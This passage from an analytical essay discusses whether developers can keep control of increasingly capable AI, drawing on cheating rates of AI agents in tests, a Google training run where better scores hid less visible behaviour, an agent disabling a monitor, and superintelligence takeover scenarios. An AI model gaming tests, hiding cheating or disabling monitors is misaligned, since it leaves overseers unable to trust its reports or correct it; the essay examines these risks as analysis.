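The six-week delay is not trivial for Anthropic, which has no clear lead over OpenAI. Six weeks is also almost half the gap between the leading models and the best downloadable one in early December. The announcement shows that a leading developer will accept some commercial risk without an accident forcing it to, but not that it would wait a year or stop using a model its own research had come to depend on.

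Most adopters face a harder decision than Anthropic, which postponed something it did not yet have. A hospital that discovers a serious fault in its AI has to withdraw a system that its staff use every day. The US defence department allowed 180 days to remove Claude, even though other suppliers were ready to take over. An organisation that needs six months to replace its AI is likely to keep using a faulty system for some of that time, even if its managers clearly see the fault.

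### From present systems to superintelligence

These results can be read as support for the view that developers will keep control of superintelligence. The two models at the top of the general benchmarks, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, are also among those that cheat least, so the more capable models have not been less obedient. Cheating rates among Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, which suggests that much of the cheating depends on how developers train each model and that they can reduce it. Google noticed its training mistake and told others about it. If each generation of AI exposes faults while they are still easy to fix, developers may learn to control very capable systems much as engineers learned to build safe aircraft.

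Pessimists point out that the same results count only the cheating that people recognised. A rate of 0.8% could mean that an agent seldom cheats, or that it seldom cheats in ways the testers notice. The difference is small while testers understand the tasks better than the agent does, but it could become very large with a superintelligence, whose work might be impossible for anyone to check. In Google's training run, for example, the better-looking number went with less visible behaviour. InternetUA also reports that, in research Anthropic published in August, models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misconduct.

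A model may also behave well in tests only because it has nothing to gain from disobeying. Gemini 4 Argon could not have taken over Google by disabling a monitor. A superintelligence might succeed in such a takeover, and its owner would then have no chance to correct its training. Aguirre's *Control Inversion* argues that an owner could lose control of even an obedient system if it worked too fast for the owner to follow, a problem that a test for cheating would not reveal.

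Bad results from present systems are stronger evidence than good ones. A method of control that fails on today's agents is unlikely to work on far more capable ones, but one that works today may stop working once the AI can outwit the people using it. Failures caused by carelessness, like Google's, are an exception, because more care can prevent a repeat. The high rates in Gray Swan's tests are therefore a good reason for a company not to give those models much freedom now, but the low rates are only a weak reason to trust their successors with an army.

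Evidence about human skill also applies only partly to superintelligence. Doctors who practise without AI for part of every week may still be able to judge a system that finds adenomas slightly better than they do. But no amount of practice would let them check a treatment based on biology that only a superintelligence has discovered. They could still test it on patients and count how many recovered, as doctors did with many drugs before anyone knew how the drugs worked. This kind of test works without understanding, but it takes time and is safe only if the first failures are small. A government could not use it to find out whether a superintelligence controlling its weapons would obey an order to stand down.
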